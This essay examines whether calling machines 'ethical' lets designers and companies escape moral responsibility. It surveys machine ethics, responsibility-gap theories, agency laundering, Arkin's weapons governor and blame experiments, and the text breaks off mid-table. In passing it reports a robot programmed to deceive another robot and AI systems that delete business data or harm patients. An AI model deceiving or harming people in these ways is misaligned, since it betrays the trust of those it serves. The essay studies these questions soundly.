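# Does building ethical machines deflect moral responsibility from designers and companies?

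## The charge against ethical machines and the machine ethicists' reply

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically. Its best-known project is the artificial moral agent, a machine built to make moral judgements without a person's input at the time. According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Mitchell Waldrop first used the field's name in 1987, in a magazine article titled "A Question of Responsibility". Responsibility is still in dispute. Critics hold that calling a machine moral helps the people and companies behind it escape responsibility for what it does. Machine ethicists reply that building ethics into a machine leaves human responsibility unchanged.

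Machine ethicists have built a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson began with MedEthEx, a program that advises whether a health-care worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind. The Andersons work with duties that bind a person unless a stronger duty overrides them, such as respecting a patient's autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) describes how they gave the program cases that people had already judged, from which it inferred a rule for conflicts between the duties. Under that rule, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. Another version, EthEl, runs on a small humanoid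 robot and determines whether to remind a patient to take a medicine and whether to notify an overseer if the patient does not take it.

Suppose EthEl reports nothing, because its rule favours the patient's refusal, and the patient falls ill. Blame could fall on the people who judged the example cases, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or care home that deployed it, or the Andersons, who chose the duties. Critics worry that people will come to accept "the robot decided" as an answer to the question of who is responsible.

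The philosopher James Moor classified such machines in 2006. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built the right behaviour in; his example is a cash machine that pays out the correct sum. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to work out what to do. A full ethical agent can make and justify moral judgements, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as an ordinary adult does. The Andersons aim to build explicit agents, and neither they nor their critics consider EthEl a full one. EthEl may not even count as explicit, since Moor expected an explicit agent to handle many kinds of situation and give persuasive reasons, which he still thought futuristic in 2007. The dispute over responsibility is mostly about explicit agents, which apply moral principles but lack the features that make adults answerable.

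The charge conflates three claims. The first is that some moral responsibility, meaning the blame or praise someone deserves for an outcome whether or not anyone gives it, passes from the makers to the machine. The second is that people who regard a machine as a moral agent blame its makers less, whoever deserves the blame. The third is that companies pay less, or face weaker rules, because they can blame the machine. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, the public might still blame a manufacturer that the courts let off, or a company might pay full compensation for a harm that everyone blames on the robot.

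### Moral action without moral agency

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, gave the general argument in 2018. She defines a moral agent as whatever a society considers responsible for its actions. If she is right, examining a robot's workings could never reveal that it is a moral agent, because a society grants that status. Societies already grant it on practical grounds when they set the age at which children become responsible for their acts, and the exact age differs between societies. Developmental psychology can inform this decision, but it is still a decision about how to run a society.

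Bryson then separates an action from the responsibility for it. She counts an action as moral when the agent has more than one option, its society regards at least one option as better than the rest, and the agent can recognise that option and act accordingly. A trained dog can meet these conditions, and programmers can build machines that do, but somebody else may still be responsible for the action. The law does not hold small children and pets responsible, even though they may well know that they could have done better. Children grow into adults who are held responsible, whereas companies mostly sell machines in finished form. Bryson asks whether a society could sustain itself after delegating responsibility to things that people specify, build, buy and sell.

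Bryson uses "artefact" to mean something that a moral agent made deliberately, and people ordinarily answer for what they do deliberately. Makers control whether and how a robot comes to exist. If it then acts as they intended, they are as responsible as if they had used any other tool, and blaming the robot amounts to disavowing the design. She places responsibility on the owner or operator in ordinary use, and on the manufacturer when the machine malfunctions.

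Makers might plead that nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. Bryson answers that people remain responsible for an outcome they deliberately blind themselves to, which is usually called wilful negligence. The same applies to makers who skip the procedures that would keep a system transparent. She does not regard machine learning as opaque in this culpable sense, because developers understand the optimisation that produced a trained system and can test its responses against a standard, even though they may not know what each component represents. Philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap deny that this is enough. They argue that when a machine learns its own behaviour, it can cause harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

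She finds one opposing argument persuasive. In the long run, treating an opaque and very complex intelligence as a moral agent might be a simpler way to control it, and the benefits of having it might outweigh the loss of some human responsibility. She replies that nobody has shown this to be necessary, and that a society should not give up responsibility on the basis of speculation. This part of her case is the most vulnerable to changes in technology, because good evidence that people could control such a system in no other way would reopen the question.

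None of this counts against EthEl itself. Bryson objects to holding a machine responsible for an outcome, and a robot can weigh autonomy against harm without anyone holding it responsible. By her definition, a society could make robots responsible by deeming them so. She argues that this would be a bad choice, because citizens might blame a robot instead of a politician for needless deaths in war, and a company might shift responsibility for its decision to automate onto the automation itself.

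In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) call this danger "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost when an organisation adopts AI systems whose moral status is disputed. They write about government offices, whose legitimacy depends on tracing decisions to officials who ultimately answer to elected politicians. They argue that these sinks result from decisions about the technology and the institution that uses it, such as whether a system keeps the records an inquiry would need, and not from the nature of AI. Officials who believe AI is bound to be unaccountable may even make it so by buying systems unfit for good government.

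Schmitz and Bryson propose that an office keep clear and just lines of accountability between humans, make sure that staff who work with a system can verify that it functions correctly, and introduce AI only where it does not weaken the office's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability. On this account, the machine's moral reasoning matters rather little, so a simple clerical program could be part of an ethics sink while a well-supervised EthEl was not.

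### Where the Andersons agree with their critics

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate answers from eight machine ethicists and commentators, who often disagree. The Andersons' answer comes close to Bryson's position. They write that their machines lack the qualities that allow people to hold humans morally responsible, and so are not full ethical agents. They think this is good, partly because they want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on its "human designers and builders". They had already distinguished doing the morally correct thing from being morally responsible for it. Responsibility, in their view, requires intentionality and free will.

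This is a good reply to the claim that responsibility really moves to the machine. Someone can build an explicit ethical agent without supposing that it takes over any responsibility, and these builders suppose that it takes over none. The reply also answers part of Bryson's complaint about opacity, because the Andersons insist that a stated principle drive the machine's behaviour, so that people can afterwards produce the principle and inspect the cases behind it. Ben Byford, writing in the same collection, objects that most machine-learning systems are black boxes, and that a moral agent made that way could leave nobody able to examine the intentions behind it.

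The Andersons say where they want blame to fall, but this is not evidence of where it does fall. They also omit the deployer, whom Bryson would look to first. A care home that relied on EthEl, a system designed for competent patients, to care for confused ones would be making a moral decision of its own. The Andersons also do not speak for the whole field. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor, expects AI with human-level knowledge to reach the status of a person, and if it does, it is hard to see how all the blame could stay with the designers.

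### The word "ethical"

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield, is more concerned with how people describe machines. She builds on the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who used the example of a landmine. The people who designed and laid the mine are far away when it explodes, but they are still morally responsible. The same would be true of a mine that assessed its surroundings before detonating, because people would have helped develop the rules for the assessment. In 2008 Johnson and Keith Miller argued that there is no truth to uncover about whether computers are moral agents. They observed that one group of scholars resists the label because it distances developers, owners and users from their responsibility. Sharkey predicts that describing machines as moral, ethical or humane will make people more likely to overlook their own responsibility for what the machines do, and may encourage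 them to hand over decisions that the machines are not fit to make.

She therefore suggests plainer names for three systems. Alan Winfield's team built a robot it described as minimally ethical. The robot simulates the results of its possible movements and can block the path of a second robot, standing in for a human, to keep it from falling into a hole. When two of these stand-ins headed for danger at once, the first robot sometimes dithered between them. Sharkey would say that this work addresses safety. The Andersons' systems, she thinks, are about patient reminders. She would call Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, software that checks whether an armed robot may fire, a "military situation advisor". In each case, she argues, programmers or users have largely settled the outcome beforehand. Winfield's later work supports her argument. He and a colleague programmed one robot to help its partner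 in a shell game and another to deceive it, and found both equally feasible.

Some of the new names fit better than others. "Safety" covers the robot at the hole. "Patient reminder" would also describe an alarm clock, but EthEl, unlike an alarm clock, weighs a patient's refusal against harm. In *Making Moral Machines* (2021), Formosa and Ryan observed that a robot designed only for safety might press patients to take their medicine every time, whatever they wanted. Fabio Fossa, a contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, imagines a clear-headed patient who decides to stop eating while a robot goes on feeding her without hurting her. This may be morally wrong even though nothing unsafe has happened. Fossa shares the fear that words like "agent" raise false expectations, but he sees no way to discuss such a case without the word "moral".

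Sharkey supports her prediction about the effect of words with reasons and examples rather than measurements, though experiments can test it. Her practical advice would hold even if the prediction were wrong, because it rests on what robots cannot do. She advises keeping robots out of roles that call for moral understanding, such as killing in war and looking after children or old people. She includes bartending, because a bartender has to judge who should not be served.

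In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen concede more to this worry than the Andersons do. They distinguish two grades of machine morality. In a system with operational morality, whatever is morally significant depends on the designers and users. A system with functional morality can itself assess moral challenges and respond to them. Neither grade amounts to full moral agency, which they say nobody has the technology to build. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) had explained that functional morality might be necessary because hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine, and perhaps none of them can fully grasp how it will respond to new inputs. They noted that a machine that causes harm in ignorance might be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, though its designers might be at fault. They also asked, without answering, whether to halt development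 until the issues of responsibility were settled.

In the book, Wallach and Allen admit that calling machines moral agents might tempt people to shift responsibility onto the machines. Allen reproduced the passage in an online discussion, *The Future of Moral Machines*, along with their answer, which draws a comparison with contract killing. Someone who hires a killer cannot escape blame by saying that the killer should have applied his own ethical standards. In milder cases too, they write, the agency of the people who work for you does not automatically absolve you.

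The comparison is a good argument against the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that any responsibility given to the machine must be taken from its makers. It is weaker in the more common case of a manufacturer that neither intended nor foresaw harm. It is a very weak reply to Sharkey, because her point is about what people will be tempted to say, and Wallach and Allen accept that the temptation exists. They returned to the charge in the title of a 2011 chapter, "Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?", where they described artificial moral agents as "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable".

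### Moral situations and moral roles

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's paper is mainly a critique of the reasons for building artificial moral agents, starting with that inevitability. They also consider the hopes that such machines would prevent harm, manage their own complexity, win public trust, refuse immoral uses, reason better than people and improve our understanding of morality. They find all of these reasons inadequate and conclude that machine ethicists now bear the burden of proof. They discuss responsibility only briefly, first in their list of earlier objections, where they cite Johnson and Miller's demand that the distribution of responsibility stay "tethered to humans", and again in an example about emergency calls.

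The example depends on a distinction between being in a moral situation and having a delegated moral role. A therapy dog in a home for old people could hurt the patients, so its trainers make it safe and reliable, but nobody requires it to reason about ethics. Corti is an AI system that listens to emergency calls and links patterns in the caller's breathing and speech to the risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on those calls, but Corti only passes information to the operator, who decides what to do and, the two authors write, holds all of the responsibility for the decision. So using machines in hospitals doesn't inevitably lead to delegating moral roles to them, and machines without such a role, such as the hospital coffee machine, don't need moral reasoning.

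"All" seems too strong even here. If Corti gave a false reading and the operator relied on it, the people who built and bought the system would surely share responsibility for the outcome. The published replies make a different point. Fossa, like Formosa and Ryan, agrees that a person remains in charge of Corti and therefore does not count it as an artificial moral agent. Fossa says it would become one if a fully automatic service replaced the operators. Formosa and Ryan turn to self-driving cars, which have no time to consult anyone in an emergency. They are right that Corti cannot serve as a model for every machine. But explaining why the human has to leave the loop does not settle who is responsible afterwards, so Johnson and Miller's demand still stands.

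van Wynsberghe and Robbins end by proposing a moratorium on the commercialisation of robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", which would protect users while academics study the issues. Winfield replied in 2019 that this was premature, since the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes. He is himself sceptical about putting them to real use, and would want public consultation first and stricter oversight afterwards. As a cure for deflected responsibility the moratorium has an odd shape. It would catch a company that advertised its robot's ethics, and might miss one that sold the same robot as merely safe.

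### Filling the gap by regulation

Formosa and Ryan separate three worries about responsibility. People may blame the robot when they ought to blame its developer or owner, nobody may be fully responsible, and it may make no sense to blame something that nobody can punish. If a machine were fully responsible, they reply, people should blame it or refuse to cooperate with it. If it is not responsible at all, its developer, owner or user is, depending on the case, and should answer for the harm even if scolding the robot improves its behaviour. If it is partly responsible, there is a real gap in responsibility, which regulation or convention can bridge. Just as a dog's owner answers for the dog without fully controlling it, regulators could make the manufacturers or owners of self-driving cars take full legal responsibility. Formosa and Ryan also cite a proposal that every user of such cars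 should pay a tax or insurance premium to cover the risk to others.

Formosa and Ryan's reply on misdirected blame is weak. They accept the emerging evidence that people treat robots as responsible when the robots are not, and reply that people need not do so. Their answer to the responsibility gap is better, but it is a legal one. Liability, the legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, can fall on a company whether or not the company deserves blame, so a rule about who pays does not settle who is morally responsible. The manufacturer would pay for the harm under one of their two remedies, and its customers would pay under the other. Formosa and Ryan say they have not fully resolved the debate.

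In the passage that Allen posted, he and Wallach predict that firms will stress how hard it is to determine liability and will encourage no-fault insurance. Firms may also find it in their interest to promote an independent legal status for machines, to limit their own obligations. Although Allen and Wallach defend artificial moral agents, their prediction is very nearly the critics' claim about consequences.

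Wallach and Allen nevertheless treated accountability as a "post hoc" matter, important but of no obvious help in building the machines. Peter Danielson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thought accountability should come first, because the institutions that assign responsibility can determine what engineers ought to build. His example was the data recorder, which aeroplanes and a growing number of trucks carried but few private cars did. A fleet operator's interests may differ from its drivers', but people who drive their own cars have little reason to install a device that could provide evidence against them. Similarly, a care home using EthEl would want to pay for a log of the reasons for the robot's silences only if it had to answer for them.

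## Philosophical arguments on whether responsibility can pass to a machine

Moral responsibility would pass from EthEl's makers to EthEl only if the makers lost it and the robot could bear it. Either could be true without the other. If the makers lost their responsibility and the robot could bear none, nobody would be responsible for the patient's illness. If the robot could bear some while the makers kept theirs, the robot could be blamed in addition to the makers.

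### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a machine can be a moral agent without having a mind. Their argument relies on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features that someone chooses to observe in a thing. A car's owner might record where she keeps it and how many people have owned it, while a mechanic records the state of the engine, and both describe the car correctly. Floridi and Sanders think that nobody can sensibly say whether something is an agent without first specifying which features they are observing.

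At the level they recommend, an agent is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive because it and its surroundings act on each other, and autonomous because it can change its state without a direct prompt from outside. It is adaptable because its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. They imagine two agents in a hospital, one human and one artificial. One kills a patient while the other cures her, but an observer who records only the three properties and the results cannot tell which agent is human.

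Most philosophers would also require a moral agent to have intentions or free will. Floridi and Sanders reply that these matter only when people ask whether the agent deserves praise or blame. They call their subject "mind-less morality" and use "accountable" in a narrow sense, to mean that an agent is the source of a harm, whether or not it could ever answer for it. To be responsible, the agent would also need the right intentions. Oedipus killed his father despite doing his best to avoid it, so on this view he was accountable but not responsible. Floridi and Sanders agree that blaming software would be ridiculous. People can still correct it, disconnect it from the network or delete it without a backup.

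In this sense EthEl might be accountable for the patient's illness, and the Andersons would be exactly as responsible as before. Read carefully, the theory therefore gives makers no excuse. But Floridi and Sanders also recommend it because the responsible person can be hard to find. Large teams write software, they reuse components of uncertain origin, and the finished program may adapt. By accepting machines as sources of evil, people can "stop the regress of looking for the responsible individual when something evil happens". This argument for the theory is more dangerous than the theory itself, since a care-home manager would be glad to have the search stop at the machine. The theory does not make repairing a robot a substitute for asking why somebody built or bought it, and Floridi and Sanders hold that those who create artificial agents have a responsibility for what they bring into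 the world.

An example from Floridi and Sanders shows how little a maker could gain from calling its machine a moral agent. In 1961 Donald Michie described Menace, a set of about 300 matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board, and a bead drawn at random from it determines the next move. After a loss the operator removes the beads for the moves played, and after a win he adds more of them. Someone who watches only a series of games sees Menace improve and so regards it as an agent. But anyone who can look into the boxes sees a fixed rule for moving beads, and at that level Menace is neither adaptable nor an agent. Floridi and Sanders think the first view suits commercial software, because its users cannot read the code. A company can therefore help to make its product a moral agent in its customers' eyes by keeping the code secret. The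 company can still read the code, though, and at that level the product is not an agent that it could hold responsible.

Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf based their reply on this difference between the user's view and the designer's. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), they asked whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it, and concluded that the designer remains strongly responsible.

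### The intentions behind the machine

Johnson argues in *Computer systems* (2006) that levels of abstraction that separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to whether it is a moral agent. On the traditional account, an action begins with mental states, including an intention to act, which cause an outward event that can help or harm somebody. Computers meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states. They have no intentions that arise from freedom, but they do have a kind of directedness, which designers create by setting them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways and which users then trigger. Johnson concludes that moral assessment should cover designer, machine and user together.

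Johnson tests this on a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in them. The program learns which methods work best, so after a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson thinks this changes nothing, because the program learns in the way its designer made it learn. People who release something they do not fully understand are taking a risk and should be careful. She considers it "dangerous" to credit computers with independent moral agency, because it encourages the belief that technology develops by a logic of its own. People who believe that are less likely to ask who designed a system and whether they could have designed it better.

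Her argument about freedom is weaker than her point about makers. She calls human freedom mysterious and admits that we cannot know whether an unpredictable computer has anything like it. That justifies doubt, but not her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents. Her point about makers doesn't need that conclusion, since somebody would have designed and deployed even a machine with free will. It does need an account of what people could foresee and control, because human intentions somewhere in the history of a harm cannot settle how much blame anyone deserves. In her landmine example, the soldiers who laid the mine did not intend to kill the child who stepped on it years later.

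### The responsibility gap

Control is where Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins. Ordinarily, he writes, the operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not. If a man burns his house down with a candle, the fault is his, but if the candle explodes, the fault is the candle-maker's. An operating manual hands control from one to the other by stating what the device will do. Learning machines upset this arrangement, because no manual can state what they will do. The argument runs as follows:

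1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings that its makers cannot predict.
3. Neither makers nor operators, therefore, have enough control over some of the things such machines do.
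4. It is therefore unjust to hold any of them responsible for those things.

Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will fall towards the best possible figure, but it could not have predicted this wait. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its makers must permit them instead of removing them.

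The argument does not make the lift responsible. Matthias attributes the bad decision to the machine, but he compares such cases to a remote-controlled vehicle lost in a sandstorm on Mars, where no person is at fault and society bears the loss. If he is right, the makers' responsibility disappears. Critics who say that it passes to the machine would be wrong about the philosophy, but they could still be right to worry, because a company has as much to gain if its responsibility disappears as if it passes to a machine.

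Lacking control over a particular decision does not by itself remove responsibility for the harm. A drunk driver cannot predict whom he will hit, but he is still responsible. Matthias grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-learning lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate issue. It is central to whether makers are responsible, because they control what they test, sell and supervise even when they do not control what the product does next. Bryson would add that deliberate ignorance is negligence. Matthias's best answer is that society needs learning machines because simpler ones cannot do the work. This is somewhat persuasive for his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no pathologist, but much less so for his example of a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child.

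Some people will still be hurt even when everyone has tested, warned and supervised properly. Königs (2022) sets two challenges for those who worry about responsibility gaps in such cases. First, they must say more precisely when gaps occur, since people plainly cannot escape responsibility just by using an autonomous machine to do harm. Second, they must explain why a gap would be bad, since societies already live with accidents for which no one is to blame. The second challenge is less convincing when the victims did not choose the risk and the company profited from it, although compensation might address much of their complaint.

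Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He rejects the assumption that AI creates a responsibility gap, which he finds both among those who want to halt AI and among those who hope to bridge the gap. He argues that responsibility is a flexible process that can extend to new technological entities. This reply gives Bryson little support, because it closes the gap partly by loosening the rule that only people take part in the practice of holding someone responsible.

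Kiener (2025) accepts that advanced AI is hard to control and understand, but argues that this creates too many responsible people rather than a responsibility gap, and that the difficulty lies in dealing with them all. This seems to describe most commercial products better. The lift had a manufacturer that chose a learning system, an owner who bought it and managers who could have kept one lift on manual control. Kiener's account also suggests how deflection might work without a gap. When many parties each deserve some blame, each has a reason to shift it elsewhere, and the machine is the only target that cannot dispute it.

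### Hidden responsibility

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, give the most exact account of this kind of pointing. They call it agency laundering, after the way criminals mix illegal money with legal income to hide its source. They hold that being responsible for something means owing others an explanation of one's reasons and intentions. A person or organisation launders its agency when it meets five conditions:

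1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It ensures that something else, such as a process, a person or another organisation, helps to cause what happens there.
3. It credits that other thing's actions with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, whether openly or by implication.
4. By doing so, it obscures the extent of its own causal role.
5. As a result, it does not adequately account for events for which it is morally responsible.

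Their clearest case is Facebook, which they had already analysed in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. In 2017 reporters at the investigative news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target a category of users named "Jew hater". The category had more than 2,200 members, which was too few for the system, so it suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had generated the categories from what users typed into their profiles, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and his co-authors accept that this was no doubt true, but object that the explanation directed attention to the algorithm and away from Facebook's decision to run the system with very little human labour. By selling the categories unchecked, Facebook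 had implied that they were suitable.

Facebook did not deny having built the system, so it arguably obscured little. The verdict depends on how full an explanation the public was entitled to, and Rubel and his co-authors expect disagreement about Facebook's duties. Under their definition, the sentencing of Eric Loomis did not involve laundering. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Loomis after consulting COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court allowed this because the judge had given independent reasons, but it prohibited courts from using the scores to decide whether or for how long to imprison someone. Rubel and his co-authors note that the judge may have been supplying reasons for a conclusion the score had already suggested to him. If so, a court could meet the requirement for independent reasons on paper even when the score strongly influenced its decision.

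Agency laundering, by definition, hides responsibility that the launderer still has. Rubel and his co-authors apply this to Matthias's robot pet. If its manufacturer sold it without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler, and then claimed that machine learning had made the injury impossible to anticipate, that claim would itself launder the manufacturer's agency. They leave open whether real responsibility gaps exist, but a company can use the idea to hide its responsibility either way.

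Calling a machine "ethical" most obviously meets the condition about morally relevant qualities, but does not by itself meet the others. The Andersons call their systems ethical, publish the principle that drives them and say they want people to bear the blame, which is close to the reverse of laundering. A care home could nevertheless meet all five conditions with their robot EthEl. The home is responsible for its residents' medicines and uses EthEl to determine when to alert a nurse. It assures families that the robot weighs each refusal of medicine ethically. When a resident falls ill, the home explains that the robot respected her autonomy, but does not mention that it cut the night staff because the robot was there. The families would then discuss the robot's principles when they should be asking about staffing.

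The labels "accurate" or "neutral" might have served the care home nearly as well as "ethical", so Amanda Sharkey's plainer names would remove only one of several means of laundering. "Ethical" may still be especially effective, because it implies that somebody or something has already dealt with the moral question. According to an article on AIhub, mislabelling functional independence as moral agency is a linguistic mechanism for deflecting responsibility. Experiments would have to test whether the label has this effect on people. Rubel and his co-authors also leave open whether someone can launder agency without meaning to. This matters here because a care home might sincerely believe what it told the families.

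### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed his ethical governor in the late 2000s with funding from the US Army. He hoped that armed robots might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers do. The governor stands between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack. It compares the available evidence with the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, which programmers have written as prohibitions and obligations. The robot may fire only if no prohibition forbids it and at least one obligation requires it. The governor then looks for a weapon and an aiming point that keep the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the target's military value.

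Arkin added a "responsibility advisor" to keep people answerable. Before a mission, the person in charge has to identify himself, review the obligations that would lead the robot to kill, and explicitly accept responsibility for them. Anyone who overrides a refusal to fire has to accept responsibility for that too. Arkin's team built prototypes and ran them in computer simulations. In one, an unmanned aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. The simulation identified the scene for the governor, so such tests could show that the software applied its rules correctly, but not that a robot would recognise a fighter or that an officer who had accepted responsibility would understand what he had accepted.

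Floridi and Sanders would count a military robot as an agent if it adapts. If it killed the wrong people, it would be accountable in their sense, so the army should repair or scrap it. This does not reduce what the army owes the victims, but it also does not establish who bears that obligation.

On Matthias's theory, the governor is unlikely to create a responsibility gap, because it stores explicit rules that people can inspect and correct. He contrasted such programs with neural networks, whose knowledge people can infer only by testing them. A gap would be more likely to arise from whatever learning system identified the targets. If that system gave the governor false information, the governor could apply every rule correctly and still permit a massacre. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, pointed out that no robot of the time could reliably tell civilians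 from combatants, and he thought that judging proportionality required a human commander.

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that fighting a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths. He ruled out the programmers because a truly autonomous weapon might act in ways they had neither intended nor foreseen, the commanding officer because the officer could not control its choices, and the machine because nobody can meaningfully punish it. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 that commanders have enough control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and can be responsible because they are in command. This reply would be stronger the more predictable a governor made the robot.

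The responsibility advisor is meant to solve Sparrow's problem by consent. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens made a similar proposal in 2015, in which a senior officer would accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever the weapons did. In an earlier article, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener rejected advance acceptance of punishment and defended a more modest practice, in which people take on a duty to answer for a harm after it has happened. He seems right, because an officer can promise to explain a killing, but agreeing to bear the penalty for it doesn't make the officer deserve that penalty.

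Wendell Wallach, who co-wrote *Moral Machines*, opposed autonomous weapons outright. ICRAC's *Moral Machines Guru takes moral high ground on autonomous weapons* reproduces his argument that letting machines pick targets is evil in itself, partly because nobody can hold a machine responsible. Nobody can hold a guided missile responsible either, but this troubles few people as long as the person who launched it can be held responsible. Wallach's reason therefore depends on Sparrow's argument that no person can be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

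In 2011 Matthias argued that the laws of war and rules of engagement are not the same as morality, so software that enforces them, such as the governor, does not give anyone moral control over a robot. If he is right, calling the governor "ethical" credits it with a quality it lacks. That would meet one of the conditions for laundering, and the responsibility advisor could help to meet the rest. Rubel and colleagues point out that a person can be the means of laundering just as well as a machine can. Noel Sharkey had listed the many people behind a military robot, from its programmers and manufacturer to the generals and officials who approve it. If an officer accepts responsibility on a screen for a target-recognition system he has never seen tested, all of them can name him as the person responsible.

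## Experiments on how people divide blame between machines and makers

Psychologists have tested parts of Sharkey's prediction about the word "moral" and parts of the wider claim that onlookers blame the makers less. They usually gave people a short story about a harm and asked who was to blame.

### Fixed totals and separate ratings

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether people blame an AI more when they think it has a mind. In the first of its three studies, 180 paid participants from the website Prolific each read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled pictures of African Americans as gorillas. They rated how far the AI could plan, make intentional decisions or feel emotions, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point on the seven-point scale of perceived mind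 was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3.0 fewer for the company. The programmer's and the government's shares did not fall significantly.

People who see minds in machines may differ from others in many ways, so the next two studies varied the description of the AI. In the second, 163 people read about an AI that either gave high-status staff priority for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. Some also read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. This time participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. The description raised the AI's rating by about two-thirds of a point. The other parties' ratings, if anything, went up slightly, but not significantly.

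The third study went back to having people divide 100% of the blame, and gave its 101 participants a story about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was named "Tony" and described as having situational awareness and playing the guitar, its share of the blame rose and the company's fell, though the company's was still larger. Both changes were barely significant on one-tailed tests, which check only for a difference in the predicted direction, and neither would have been significant on the usual two-tailed test.

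So the company benefited only when participants divided a fixed total of blame, partly because of arithmetic. If the AI's share rises by five points, the other shares must together fall by five, even if the participant is as angry with the company as before. A fixed total can still show which party benefits, in this case the company and not the programmer. But showing whether people blame anyone less requires separate ratings, which let a participant give both the AI and the company the highest score. Joo suggests instead that separate scales made it harder for participants to tell the parties' roles apart, but also advises caution because the result depends on the measure.

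Only separate ratings let participants blame two parties fully, as Wallach and Allen would blame both a hired killer and the client. Asking participants to divide a fixed total suits questions like how a jury should split the cost of an injury.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, had people rate blame for the machine and the humans separately, and addressed Sharkey's point about words more directly. In their first study, 145 people each read about eight accidents, such as one in which a metal rod impaled a car worker's shoulder. Half the stories mentioned "an autonomous robot" without blaming anyone, and the other half called the same thing "a machine". On seven-point scales, the word "robot" raised people's estimate of the thing's capacity to think and choose by 0.27 points and their blame of it by 0.29. Blame for the manager in charge of safety changed by 0.03 points, with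 a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15. A second study of 143 people found the same effect on ratings of the machine but did not ask about managers. In a third, people blamed a military robot more for a civilian's death when it was more sophisticated, but they blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about as much either way.

This is good evidence that one flattering label does not protect the people in charge from blame. It's weaker evidence about makers, because the manager worked for the business using the machine. Dawtry and Callan also described the manager as directly responsible for employees' safety, which left participants little room to excuse the manager.

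### Where mock jurors moved the AI's share

Real juries cannot assign fault to software, because the law does not recognise it as a person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where jurors place the fault that they would have assigned to software if they could. They preregistered the study and recruited 199 Americans on Prolific as mock jurors. They first taught the jurors that a party is legally at fault if it was careless, the harm would not have happened without that carelessness, and it could have foreseen the results. Each juror then judged two of four stories about generative AI. The stories involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

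In the first phase, jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Across all individual story judgements, jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 of 389. They did so much more often in the two stories where the deploying company had a part in causing the harm, the manuscript (40%) and the deleted data (37%), than in the kidnapping (16%) and the weight-loss plan (10%).

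Some jurors reasoned as the critics fear. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and the company none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% for the same deletion, but noted that it could delete files only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

In the second phase, the researchers told the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors, identified as P167, P099 and P033, had given identical first answers about the manuscript. Their second answers were quite different:

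| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
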